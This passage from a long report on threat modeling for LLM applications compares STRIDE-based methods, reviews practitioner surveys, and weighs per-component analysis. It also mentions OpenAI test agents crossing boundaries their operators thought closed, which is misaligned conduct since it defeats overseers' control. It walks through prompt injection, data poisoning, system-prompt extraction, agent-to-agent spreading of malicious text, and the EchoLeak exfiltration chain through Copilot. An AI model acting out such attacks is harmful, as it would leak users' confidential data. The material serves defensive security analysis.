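- Model: corrupting its logic, extracting it, and "policy exfiltration", which means querying a model repeatedly to learn the rules it enforces.
- Inputs: prompt injection, denial of service, evasion (altering an input to get a wrong result) and interception.

*ThreatFinderAI.* This is the only one of the three with software support. Von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024), in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, describe seven steps:

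1. The analyst names the most important asset and the property it needs, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The analyst draws the system using a library of 72 symbols for AI assets.
3. The tool reads the list of assets from the diagram.
4. It looks up threats to those assets in collections from ENISA, OWASP and MITRE.
5. The analyst decides which suggested threats to keep.
6. The tool suggests controls.
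7. The analyst estimates how often each remaining risk might occur and what it would cost, and the tool simulates the losses 100,000 times.

### ThreatFinderAI's own tests

Von der Assen and colleagues had a platform for sharing clinical data analysed by four experts, who found 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then used ThreatFinderAI to analyse the same platform. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist, had found every relevant threat.

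This is less impressive than it sounds, because the tool's collection held 96 threats, including all 44 from the experts. Participants chose from this list, so anyone who accepted all of it would have missed none of the experts' threats. The researchers acknowledge that users still have to discard less relevant threats, but don't report how many the participants wrongly kept.

In the second test, a law firm wanted a language model to draft objection letters from its customer records and a commercial provider's case files. The firm chose the confidentiality of customer data as its goal, so the tool highlighted threats to it. The team set the case files aside as not critical to the company. The three remaining threats were leaks through the prompt, sensitive data in the output, and theft from the customer database. Prompt injection was not among them, although the model would read the case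 files, which come from outside the firm.

Analysts who start from the most important asset can miss an attack that begins at an unimportant one. But in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, participants who used a risk-first technique found twice as many high-priority threats as those who ranked risks last.

The loss simulation also needs checking. The firm estimated that it might lose customers up to five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. The tool's "pessimistic" total was about 2.67 million francs, but five losses at the highest estimated cost would total only 2.5 million. The firm had given 90% ranges, so a higher total was possible, but it should be much less likely than the one-in-five chance that "pessimistic" implies.

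### Coverage of the OWASP list

Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues focused on four processes and the data flows in and out of them. The processes read PDF attachments, handle validated emails, prepare customer records and write reports. They count only three LLM-assisted processes in the system and don't explain the difference. They matched each method's threats to the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, and the table shows how many processes and flows each method marked for each risk.

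| OWASP risk | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | None | 4 processes | 4 processes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4 processes | 3 flows | 4 processes, 3 flows |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | None | None | None |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 processes, 5 flows | 4 processes, 5 flows | 8 flows |
| Improper output handling | None | None | None |
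| Excessive agency | None | None | None |
| System prompt leakage | None | None | None |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Misinformation | None | None | None |
| Unbounded consumption | 2 processes | 2 processes | 2 processes |

ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI covered the same four of the nine applicable risks, and the AI-as-a-Service framework covered three. The researchers conclude that ThreatFinderAI had the broadest support, although it marked only a few more elements than ADMIn (21 against 18).

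### Where the gaps come from

The AI-as-a-Service framework missed prompt injection because its lists come from research on attacking models. They include evasion, but no attack in which the model treats an input as an instruction. The result also depends on how strictly the researchers matched threats to the OWASP list. They write that evasion can "bypass intended processing logic", which comes close to describing prompt injection, but they didn't credit the framework with covering that threat. But they accepted that it could address data poisoning through STRIDE's tampering class, although its lists don't name that attack.

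System prompt leakage is a similar case. ADMIn's policy exfiltration arguably covers an attacker who questions a chatbot until they work out its hidden rules. The researchers say they left a category blank whenever the match was unclear.

The other four gaps have more to do with how the methods work:

- *Supply chain vulnerabilities.* Without diagram elements for third-party components, nothing prompts the analyst to ask about them. Von der Assen and colleagues do advise drawing the data collection behind a pre-trained model, even when a provider handles it. The diagram in this trial showed only the company's running system.
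- *Improper output handling.* This happens when other software uses a model's output without checking it, for example if the support assistant's tool runner paid any refund the model requested. ADMIn's categories are data, model and inputs, with no category for outputs that cause harm further on. The trial also stopped at the flows leaving the four processes, so it didn't examine the software that receives them.
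- *Excessive agency.* A model has excessive agency if it can do more than its task requires. This is a fault in its permissions, which an ordinary data-flow diagram doesn't show. ADMIn's standard diagram has a step called "decision making", but none of its nine attacks concerns a model with too much power to decide.
- *Misinformation.* Like STRIDE, all three methods look mainly for attacks, so they overlook wrong answers that no attacker caused.

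Some of the blanks may also be correct. For example, the company's models may not have excessive agency if they can only write reports for a person to check. Nobody established which of the nine weaknesses the system had, so the table shows which topics a method raises but not whether it found the system's actual flaws. Listing every OWASP category without examining the system would score higher than all three methods.

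The trial also had no group using ordinary STRIDE, so it can't show that any adapted method is better than the original. The researchers nevertheless describe traditional methods as insufficient for generative AI.

### What the developers thought

Seven members of the company's development team rated each method on seven dimensions, such as whether it found important threats and how much effort regular use would take. ThreatFinderAI scored highest on all seven. The developers gave all three methods their lowest scores for finding threats that involve people's behaviour, such as trusting a model's output too much.

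ADMIn scored below the AI-as-a-Service framework on at least five dimensions, including whether it found important threats. This is surprising because ADMIn found prompt injection, which the other framework had missed and which the developers consistently named as one of the most valuable findings. The researchers suggest that ADMIn lost points because the company rents its models, which makes a third of the method largely irrelevant. If so, ADMIn suited a customer of AI services less well than Kumar and colleagues had hoped.

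The developers rated the methods' effort after reading a report by the researchers, without using the methods themselves, so their ratings are guesses. The report also included the coverage results, which may have influenced the ratings. Their comments on adoption are probably more reliable, because they know their own routines. They asked for templates, a short training session and a link to the ticketing system where they already track work.

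### Older evidence on plain STRIDE

The evidence on how well people use ordinary STRIDE is stronger, although it comes from systems without language models. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) observed 57 master's students over three years. Teams of three to five analysed a digital newspaper system, and two experts determined which threats applied. In the third year, the system had login and access controls, and only one expert marked the work.

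| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 4 |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Share of reported threats that were correct | 81% | 76% |
| Share of applicable threats that teams found | 36% | 31% |

The students rarely reported false threats, but they missed about two thirds of the real ones. Their rate of 1.8 threats an hour falls by half when the time spent writing the threats up is included. They found the method fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent longer didn't find more.

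Scandariato and colleagues took their list of applicable threats from STRIDE's threat trees, so threats outside STRIDE could not count as missed. Their study measures how well people apply the method, whereas the 2026 trial mostly measures what the methods' lists contain. Methods for LLM applications need both tests, because even a complete list is of little use if the team overlooks most of it.

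Changing the procedure may not help much either. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, Mbaka and Tuma (2022) had 45 students analyse a home monitoring system using either STRIDE-per-element or a variant that goes through the interactions between elements. They found no significant difference in the share of correct threats or in the number found per hour, but they couldn't show that the variants were equivalent. The original experiment had found a significant difference in the share of existing threats that teams discovered, a measure the replication did not test.

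### A more convincing test

A better comparison would use several LLM applications, each with a known set of flaws. Researchers could plant some of the flaws and find others by attacking the applications. Adamov and colleagues' test of ThreMoLIA used known flaws but didn't penalise false alarms. Some components should therefore have no known flaws, so that a method loses points if it reports every threat for every component. The flaws also shouldn't come from a list that one of the methods already uses, such as the OWASP collection that ThreatFinderAI draws on.

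People who didn't design the methods should do the analysis, working separately and recording their time. One group should use ordinary STRIDE, and another should have only a list of common LLM risks. If the group with only the list did as well as the others, a team could use the list instead of a method.

The number of teams also matters because teams differ widely. If they vary as much as those in the newspaper study, a standard calculation gives about 45 teams per method for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 15 percentage points in the share of threats found. About nine per method would be enough if one method doubled the share from 36% to 72%. Scandariato and colleagues needed three years of courses to observe 14 teams.

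## Whether practitioners threat-model AI before release

Experiments with students and volunteers can't show whether teams threat-model AI features in their everyday work. The best measure would be the share of AI features that had a documented threat model before launch. It should count features rather than companies, because a company may threat-model some features and skip others. Suppose 100 companies each release ten AI features and threat-model one. All 100 could honestly say that they threat-model their AI systems, although only 10% of the features had a threat model. The date matters too, because a threat model written after launch can't keep a bad design from reaching customers.

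None of the studies and surveys below measures what share of practitioners threat-model AI before release. The researchers asked whether practitioners know about attacks on models, how much they worry about them, and which controls their organisations have. The answers are indirect evidence of how many teams could threat-model an AI feature, and they suggest some reasons why a team might not.

The term "threat model" can also mislead, because researchers who study attacks on models use it to mean a set of assumptions about an attacker, such as what the attacker knows, can change and wants. A paper about threat models in practice may therefore contain no data on whether companies write threat models in the engineering sense.

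### Studies of machine-learning practitioners

In the first of these studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on their machine-learning systems. At each, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, about a third worked in cybersecurity, and none were start-ups.

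All 28 knew the Security Development Lifecycle, Microsoft's process for building secure software, which includes threat modeling. Few had extended that kind of work to machine learning. Five had a working knowledge of attacks on models, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst named targeted phishing emails and malware as the main threats and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

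This often-cited study gives two versions of its most quoted number. The introduction reports that 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The findings report 22 of 25, because three government organisations didn't answer the question satisfactorily. The larger count probably includes those three. The difference hardly matters, since the shares are 89% and 88%, and only three organisations said they secured their systems. Two other breakdowns, by type of organisation and by the attack that worried each organisation most, add up to 29 instead of 28.

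Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) came closest to watching people threat-model. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, they interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups with fewer than 200 employees. Each participant described a machine-learning project, drew its pipeline and discussed what could threaten it, which roughly covers Shostack's questions "What are we working on?" and "What can go wrong?"

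The participants often drew one or more whole pipelines, while most academic work covers a single model in isolation. They had more trouble with the threats, and might start a sentence with altered inputs and finish it with cryptographic keys. Bieringer and colleagues concluded that most participants lacked an adequate understanding of how to secure machine learning in production, and more than a third felt insecure about the subject. Of the 14 who filled in a questionnaire, 13 said performance was on their company's checklist for AI, but only 6 said security was.

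Mixing ordinary security with machine-learning security is partly a strength for threat modeling, though the researchers treat it as a weakness. A threat model of the whole system needs to cover both, because an attacker who steals a key can do as much damage as one who alters an input. The risk is that someone who thinks mainly about keys never considers poisoning.

The paper dates its interviews to April to July 2019, but they probably took place later, because it also says they were remote due to the COVID-19 pandemic. Two large multinationals refused to take part after internal risk assessments, so the results apply only to small companies.

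Boenisch, Battis and colleagues ran an online survey between July and October 2020 for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (2021). After removing students, they had 83 complete responses, mostly from people working in Europe. Although the questionnaire briefly explained four attacks, including poisoning and altered inputs, 24% of the participants had never heard of any of them. Yet 65% considered securing their models important or very important.

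People who rated security as important didn't know noticeably more about it (the correlation was 0.07). Years of experience with machine learning correlated more strongly with knowledge (0.36), and company size had no significant effect. Concern alone therefore seems unlikely to produce a good threat model. The sample may also make practitioners look more security-aware than they are, because Boenisch and colleagues recruited volunteers for a study about security awareness and accept that it may have attracted people with more interest in the subject than most.

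A later and larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked 139 participants whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes. Only five described attacks on machine learning, three involving altered inputs and two involving poisoning. In two of the altered-input cases, the participants doubted that the failure was intentional. In one of the poisoning cases, a partner's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Six of the other replies described data breaches, four described ordinary attacks such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine were too vague to classify.

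Participants also explained why they considered particular attacks relevant or irrelevant to their own systems. Their answers resemble an unwritten threat model. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't reach the training data, followed by reasons specific to the application and doubts that anyone would bother to attack. To test whether people were answering carefully, the researchers included an invented attack that supposedly deletes a model before it is trained. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some were still highly concerned about it.

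The same group's next survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), suggests that some of these dismissals are mistaken. It surveyed 271 practitioners between April and July 2023, 201 of whom answered every question. About 72% said that outsiders had no access to their training data. But at least 42% of those respondents took some of their data from public sources, and one in ten took more than three quarters of it from them. An attacker who can't reach such a company's database could still change the public pages that feed it. A data-flow diagram that begins at the source of the data would show this risk, which a quick judgement that "nobody can access our data" would miss.

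The survey mainly checked whether academic attacks make realistic assumptions, and often they don't. Of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues compared with practice, most assume that the attacker can alter 10% to 30% of the training data. In the survey, the share of data from public sources was usually either much larger or zero. This mismatch is less reassuring because the later experiments with a near-constant number of poisoned documents suggest that an attacker may need only a tiny share. Participants who knew about AI security also gave outsiders about as much access as those who didn't, though they may not have been the ones who decided on access.

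This study used "threat model" in the researchers' sense, so it doesn't show how many of the participants' companies had written one. It also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, because the researchers wanted participants who dealt directly with models or data. The retailer's developers, who call a hosted model through a vendor's interface, might not have qualified.

The newest and smallest academic study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference, and separately tested training exercises on 15 students. Five of the 12 professionals had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. A background in security was associated with concern about attacks on models, but a background in machine learning was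 not.

The survey asked about STRIDE, but only how relevant its classes are to machine learning. The professionals considered information disclosure and tampering the most critical and worried least about denial of service and elevation of privilege. Those would be poor priorities for an agent, because elevation of privilege covers a customer's email triggering a refund. The participants may have been thinking of models that only make predictions.

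The paper's sample of 12 people is too small to represent an industry. Some of its percentages, such as 68% and 95%, don't match any whole number of people out of 12. The paper also describes the study by Boenisch and colleagues, an online questionnaire with 83 participants, as interviews with 72.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) concludes that the security of machine-learning systems still depends largely on individual practitioners' awareness, which is generally low. That is plausible, but one of the main studies behind the claim is a 2020 survey by Boenisch and colleagues, which predates ChatGPT and so can't show how much practitioners have learned since.

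### Surveys of security teams

Surveys of security staff are more recent and often larger, but companies with something to sell ran many of them. The one about threat modeling has little to do with AI. Shostack + Friends Blog's *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025* summarises a report by the community Threat Modeling Connect, with contributions from more than 60 organisations. In that report, 88% of respondents said STRIDE was part of their company's approach, and 37% of organisations named diagrams as a main source of information for finding threats.

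These organisations probably do far more threat modeling than most, since people who answer a threat modeling community's survey tend to practise it. The 88% is a share of respondents, not products, and the summary has no figure for AI systems. The survey does show that a company introducing threat modeling for AI features would probably be extending STRIDE. The lower figure for diagrams is more surprising because STRIDE-per-element depends on a diagram, though some of the other organisations may draw one without treating it as a main source.

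The AI Security Decisions Report, published in September 2026 by security professionals Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, is the survey closest to the retailer's situation. More than 300 security professionals answered questions about how their organisations secure AI. According to Zeltser (2026), in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*, they relied most often on general security tools they already had, followed by features built in by AI and cloud providers, then controls their own staff had built, and finally products made specifically for AI security.

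Three kinds of asset were least likely to have controls of their own:

- The orchestration layer, which connects a model to tools and data. In the support assistant, this is roughly prompt assembly and the tool runner.
- Runtime data, meaning the prompts, retrieved content and memory that pass through an agent.
- Agent identities, the credentials an agent acts with, such as the retailer's payment key.

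Respondents most often named runtime data and agent identities as their biggest worries, so many of them are aware of the gap. The survey doesn't show that their teams skipped threat modeling. A team might threat-model its agent and decide that existing access controls are enough, while another might buy a specialised product without analysing anything.

BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025) reports the closest figure to the share of organisations that threat-model AI before release. SandboxAQ, which sells AI security products, surveyed more than 100 senior security leaders in the US and the EU and found that 79% of organisations used AI in production and 28% had carried out a full AI-specific security assessment.

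At most about 35% of organisations using AI in production (28 out of 79) had done an assessment, assuming every organisation with an assessment was using AI this way. With a sample of roughly 100, the 28% could be off by about 9 percentage points either way. It also differs from the share of AI features with a threat model because it counts organisations, an assessment could be a test of a finished system without any written threat model, and some of the assessments may have come after launch. An organisation might also have written a threat model for each feature without considering this a "full" assessment. The share of AI features with a threat model could therefore be higher or lower than 28%.

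Other surveys describe a similar gap. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), based on more than 500 security professionals, reports that encryption and governance are becoming common, while adversarial testing and AI incident response plans remain uneven. Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) found that 15% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving generative AI in the past year. *The Governance Gap* (2026), from the investment firm Georgian, reports that the security of AI products seems to lag behind their adoption and that companies rely heavily on manual controls for them. Kiteworks' *AI Security Threats Surge* describes a survey of 500 security practitioners and decision-makers by Traceable by Harness, another vendor.

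A skills survey came from O'Reilly, which publishes technical books and courses. As SecureWorld reports, it covered more than 1,300 IT professionals in 2024.

| Survey | Who answered | Who ran it | What it covers about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of Threat Modeling, in Shostack + Friends Blog | More than 60 organisations | A threat modeling community | Nothing in the published highlights |
| AI Security Decisions Report, in Zeltser | More than 300 security professionals | Two security professionals | Controls, worries and accountability |
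| SandboxAQ, in BetaNews | More than 100 security leaders | A security vendor | Security assessments and strategy |
| HiddenLayer | More than 500 security professionals | A security vendor | Testing, monitoring and incident response |
| Traceable by Harness, in Kiteworks | 500 security practitioners and decision-makers | A security vendor | Attacks and developers' attitudes |
| Georgian | 252 technical decision-makers | An investment firm, with a research company | Controls and incidents |
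| O'Reilly, in SecureWorld | More than 1,300 IT professionals | A training publisher | Shortages of AI security skills |

A company that sells protection for AI systems gains from showing that most customers lack it. Its involvement affects which questions people are asked and which answers make the headlines, though it doesn't by itself make the figures false. The vendor figures and the studies of practitioners still support the same conclusion. Those studies have commercial ties too. Microsoft staff wrote the 2020 one, and a co-author of three others worked at the company QuantPi. But Boenisch and colleagues, who worked at German research institutes and a university, also found low awareness of attacks and protections.

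### Teams that build on language models

The evidence is thinnest for companies like the retailer. The studies up to 2022 collected their answers before LLM applications were common, and the 2023 survey excluded people who only used a chatbot. The vendor surveys cover generative AI, but their respondents are mostly security leaders, who may not know what a product team did before a particular launch. The seven developers who rated three methods for Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues worked on an LLM product, but they all belonged to one company and were judging an analysis someone else had done.

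A threat model for an LLM application also needs information from both developers and the security team. At the retailer, the developers know that prompt assembly adds old tickets to the context window, and the security team knows what an attacker could do with that. Interviewing both groups about one recent feature would reveal more than another questionnaire about general awareness. Siva Kumar and colleagues have already interviewed two people per organisation. In a new version of that study, interviewers could ask to see the threat model and check its date, so that people couldn't count an informal chat as one.

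### Why teams might skip it

None of these studies asked teams why they released a particular AI feature without a threat model. The reported obstacles therefore mostly apply to AI security in general, and their link to threat modeling is an inference.

In Zeltser's summary, the head of security or a central security team was mainly accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no main owner, and another one in eight said their organisation hadn't settled who was accountable. So at about a quarter of organisations, no single person was clearly responsible for requesting a threat model.

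*Missing skills.* In the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 82% of practitioners reported knowing about machine learning, 34.5% about security and 28.7% about machine-learning security. Only 17.3% reported all three. In the O'Reilly survey, 33.9% of respondents reported a shortage of AI security skills, particularly for new vulnerabilities such as prompt injection. O'Reilly, which sells training, concluded that "continuous, high-quality training is no longer optional". Shortages aren't specific to AI, since more respondents (38.9%) reported one in cloud security.

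A lack of skills doesn't fully explain why teams don't threat-model. Someone who has never heard of membership inference can still diagram the support assistant and notice that customers' emails end up in its search index. A team that starts with Shostack's four questions may do better than one that waits to hire an expert. Training still matters for finding attacks that a diagram doesn't suggest.

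Release pressure may explain why some teams don't secure AI before launch. An IT manager in Lakera's survey said, "Our adoption has been faster than our ability to build safeguards." In the survey that Kiteworks describes, 74% of respondents said that developers see security as an obstacle to AI innovation, but the respondents were security staff and decision-makers, and developers might disagree. Georgian's finding that deployment is outpacing governance is also consistent with this explanation, but it doesn't show that deadlines are the cause, since teams could be equally slow to secure a product that nobody was rushing to launch.

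Some practitioners also expect security to make their models worse. About two thirds of the small group that Kakkad and colleagues surveyed thought that security practices could affect a model's accuracy. Some countermeasures do have side effects. For example, OpenAI's training on ranked instructions made a model refuse more harmless requests. Drawing a diagram and listing threats takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy, so practitioners with this concern have good reason to choose countermeasures carefully but little reason to skip the analysis.

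*Reliance on the model provider.* One organisation told Siva Kumar and colleagues that it used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply "these robust algorithms and platforms". The researchers also found that many security analysts wrongly assumed popular machine-learning libraries had already withstood attacks on models. Provider features were the second most common way of securing AI in the 2026 survey, so many organisations may still expect providers to supply this protection.

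Leaving security to the vendor is partly reasonable, since the vendor is in a better position to train a model to resist prompt injection. But a retailer that does so will miss the threats that come from its own design, such as a refund tool that never checks who placed the order.

In 2022, 49.6% of participants in a survey by Grosse and colleagues considered an attack on their AI systems in the next 12 months unlikely or very unlikely. Many may have been right, since an internal model that reads a company's own measurements has few attackers. The same judgement would be wrong for an assistant that answers emails from anyone, and a team that has never listed who can write to the assistant's context window may not notice the difference.

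### What seems to help

None of the studies follows teams that introduced threat modeling for AI, so there is no direct evidence about what led teams to keep using it. Several correlations and one line of experiments offer hints.

In 2022, Grosse and colleagues tested what predicted how many countermeasures an organisation had from a list that included documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Organisations had more countermeasures if they had already experienced an attack, expected one, or had been running models for longer. Knowledge of machine-learning security also predicted the number, but company size did not. These correlations don't show the direction of cause. An attack may push a company to improve its defences, but a company with better monitoring may also notice more attacks.

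In the 2026 survey, respondents whose organisations hadn't settled who was accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose head of security was accountable. Zeltser recommends that organisations settle accountability first. The comparison is based on a small group, and organisations that are new to AI may have neither an owner nor controls yet. Even so, naming an owner takes little effort. For the support assistant, the owner could be the developer who approves releases, with the security team reviewing the threat model.

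The best experimental evidence comes from outside machine learning. Boenisch and colleagues describe studies by Naiakshina and colleagues in which computer science students wrote software. The students put functionality before security, and they used security measures significantly more often only when the researchers explicitly asked for them. Knowing about security didn't guarantee a secure program. This suggests that a company will get more threat models by requiring one before release than by running an awareness campaign, though students following instructions in an experiment may behave differently from a team with a deadline.

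The professionals surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues suggested training machine-learning engineers, hiring people to attack the system, and having AI teams work with security teams. These suggestions are opinions, but they fit the finding that concern about attacks is linked more to security experience than to machine-learning experience. The developers in the trial by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues asked for smaller changes, such as templates and a connection to their ticketing system, which a company could provide in a week.

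Organisational changes may matter more than tools. In the O'Reilly article *The State of AI Security*, Loukides (2026) argues that defenders already benefit from AI tools but will need new policies, budgets and ways of thinking to succeed. The argument covers security work in general, but it would also apply to threat models that a language model drafts, because someone still needs time to review them.

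Grosse and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, analysed 32 AI security incidents and found that many stemmed from failures to follow established security and privacy practices. An ordinary threat model should catch many of these failures, although 32 known incidents are a small and probably unrepresentative sample of what has gone wrong. For direct attacks on AI, Grosse and colleagues thought access control might help, but they found little research on best practices.

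The share of AI features with a threat model before launch is unknown. A rough guess is that it is below half, based mainly on one vendor's survey of about 100 security leaders, along with studies that found little knowledge of attacks on AI systems. A company can measure its own share by listing every AI feature it released in the past year and counting those with a threat model that is dated before the launch and names at least one threat and a planned response.

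## Whether component-by-component analysis suits language models

A team that threat-models an AI feature before release will probably start with a data-flow diagram and the STRIDE classes. Some security practitioners doubt that analyzing the diagram part by part suits a language model, however carefully the team does it.

### The case against

In its February 2026 guidance, Microsoft identifies three characteristics that set AI systems apart:

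- Nondeterminism: the same input can produce different outputs, so a team has to think about a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures.
- Instruction-following bias: developers optimise models to be helpful and compliant, which makes manipulation easier when instructions and data arrive together.
- System expansion through tools and memory: an agent can call other software, save information and start workflows, so a failure in one component can quickly compound in others.

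STRIDE-per-element first assigns each part a fixed type, such as process or data store. According to Bishop Fox, an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. The support assistant runs as a process, acts like a user when it requests a refund, and acts as a data flow when it passes text from an old ticket to a customer. All six STRIDE checks still apply if it is drawn as a process, but the answers depend on whose text it is acting on. Microsoft's *Microsoft SDL: Evolving security practices for an AI-powered world* says that AI "dissolves the discrete trust zones" that the company's development process used to assume.

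Security properties are also yes-or-no, as Infosecurity Magazine points out, while a model's behaviour is probabilistic. Testing replies can't settle whether customers can read each other's tickets. If one reply in 2,000 leaked a ticket, a test of 1,000 replies would find no leak about 61% of the time.

Other failures arise between components that each work correctly. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) cites a case on GitHub in which injected instructions made an agent read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing changes are both normal actions for a coding agent, and only the sequence was harmful.

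Analyzing components separately can also miss the spread of malicious text that copies itself between agents. Suppose each compromised agent in two departments infects on average 0.6 agents in its own department and 0.5 in the other. An analyst who studied either department alone would expect the outbreak to die out. Across both departments, however, each compromised agent infects 1.1 others on average, so the outbreak grows. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* gives a similar calculation, also with assumed numbers, in which the growth factor is 1.092 and falls to 0.381 when the agents are isolated and what they store is limited.

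Harm can also occur without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. A user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to the user's colleagues reveals the reason. The agent had permission to read the calendar and to send the email. An analyst checking the email flow for information disclosure would probably think of eavesdroppers, but this leak doesn't involve one.

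### Treating the model as one untrusted process

The reply to these objections is that the analyst doesn't need to understand the model's behaviour. The analyst draws the model as a single process that an attacker may already control, gives it no authority of its own, and applies the ordinary method to everything around it. This is Brauchler's exercise of replacing the model with an attacker. The least-trusted-input rule then determines which of the model's requests the surrounding code should carry out.

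This answers the objection about roles, because the model now has only one, and much of the objection about probability. If the tool runner never refunds more than the order total, that limit holds whatever the model requests, so the property is yes-or-no again. The probability objection still applies to properties of the output itself, such as whether a reply is true.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) presents six designs based on the idea. In all six, once the agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. The designs differ in how much the agent can still do and what injected text can still affect.

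| Design | How it works | What injected text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The choice of action, if the user's request is hostile |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
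| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the untrusted text | The values it extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the data | The data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The database query that the model made from the request |

Each design makes the agent less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they rely on the current kind of language model.

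Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the reply a formal basis for agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. He compares the agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and controls but never obeys injected instructions. The agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks nothing that the twin wouldn't also leak. For example, if a user wants an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar doesn't violate relative security, because the twin would send it too, but one that obtains a password reset code does.

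Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text. He checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that secrets don't affect when the model obeys an injection. It covers attackers who see the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their exact timing. It covers only leaks, so it wouldn't apply to a fraudulent refund.

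### What the reply gives up

An analyst can bound the damage a language model could cause without predicting what the model will do. Suppose a retailer lets its assistant grant goodwill refunds of up to $30, three times a year per account. No account can then take more than $90 a year through these refunds. The retailer still needs tests and monitoring to find out how often the assistant refuses honest customers or pays dishonest ones.

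The reply fails when the useful task needs the authority. David C describes a recruitment system where a model scores CVs and a candidate hides text in theirs telling the model to approve it. Under the least-trusted-input rule, once the model reads the CV, it should have only the candidate's privileges. Candidates have no right to decide who gets an interview, so the rule, strictly applied, leaves the model nothing useful to do. Goodwill refunds have the same problem, because the assistant has to judge a complaint written by the person who will get the money. The retailer can limit the amount, have an employee decide, or accept some fraud.

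Dongol's theorem has the same limit. An assistant that must reply after reading an email can't reply if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool. His comparison doesn't detect this, because the twin loses the tool too. A monitor that blocks every call would pass the comparison, so he recommends checking separately that the agent can still complete its task. He also excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, as the support assistant's does.

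Checking each call separately isn't enough either. The calendar agent was allowed both to read events and to send email, so the surrounding code has to track which data goes into which message. This argument also holds only if the surrounding controls work. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents crossed boundaries that their operators believed they could not cross.

### EchoLeak as a test case

EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real case for testing both positions. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. An outsider could send an employee an email that later made Copilot pass confidential data to the outsider's server, without the employee clicking anything. The security company Aim Labs built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in May. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports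 no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw in a real attack.

The table follows the data through the system. The middle column is an estimate of what an analyst using STRIDE-per-element would have listed.

| Data flow | Threats the analysis would probably list | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender to employee's mailbox | Forged sender, altered or intercepted email, flood of messages | The email arrived unaltered, with instructions that seemed meant for the employee |
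| Mailbox to Copilot's context | Someone tampers with stored email | Nobody broke in, because anyone can add text to a mailbox by sending an email |
| Internal files and chats to Copilot's context | Copilot reads files the employee may not see | Copilot had the employee's own permissions |
| Copilot's answer to employee's screen | Another person sees the answer | The answer contained an image address with confidential data in it |
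| Employee's software to outside server | Confidential data leaves the company | The software loaded the image automatically through an approved Microsoft Teams service, which contacted the outside server |

The analysis would have listed the leak itself, and Microsoft already had controls against it. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, its web page could load images only from approved domains, and a classifier was meant to detect injected instructions. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), Microsoft had also been warned in February 2024 about a similar path from an email to an outside link, and fixed it that July. Each control had a gap, and a single email could pass through all of them. That was probably the main failure, rather than a threat missing from the list.

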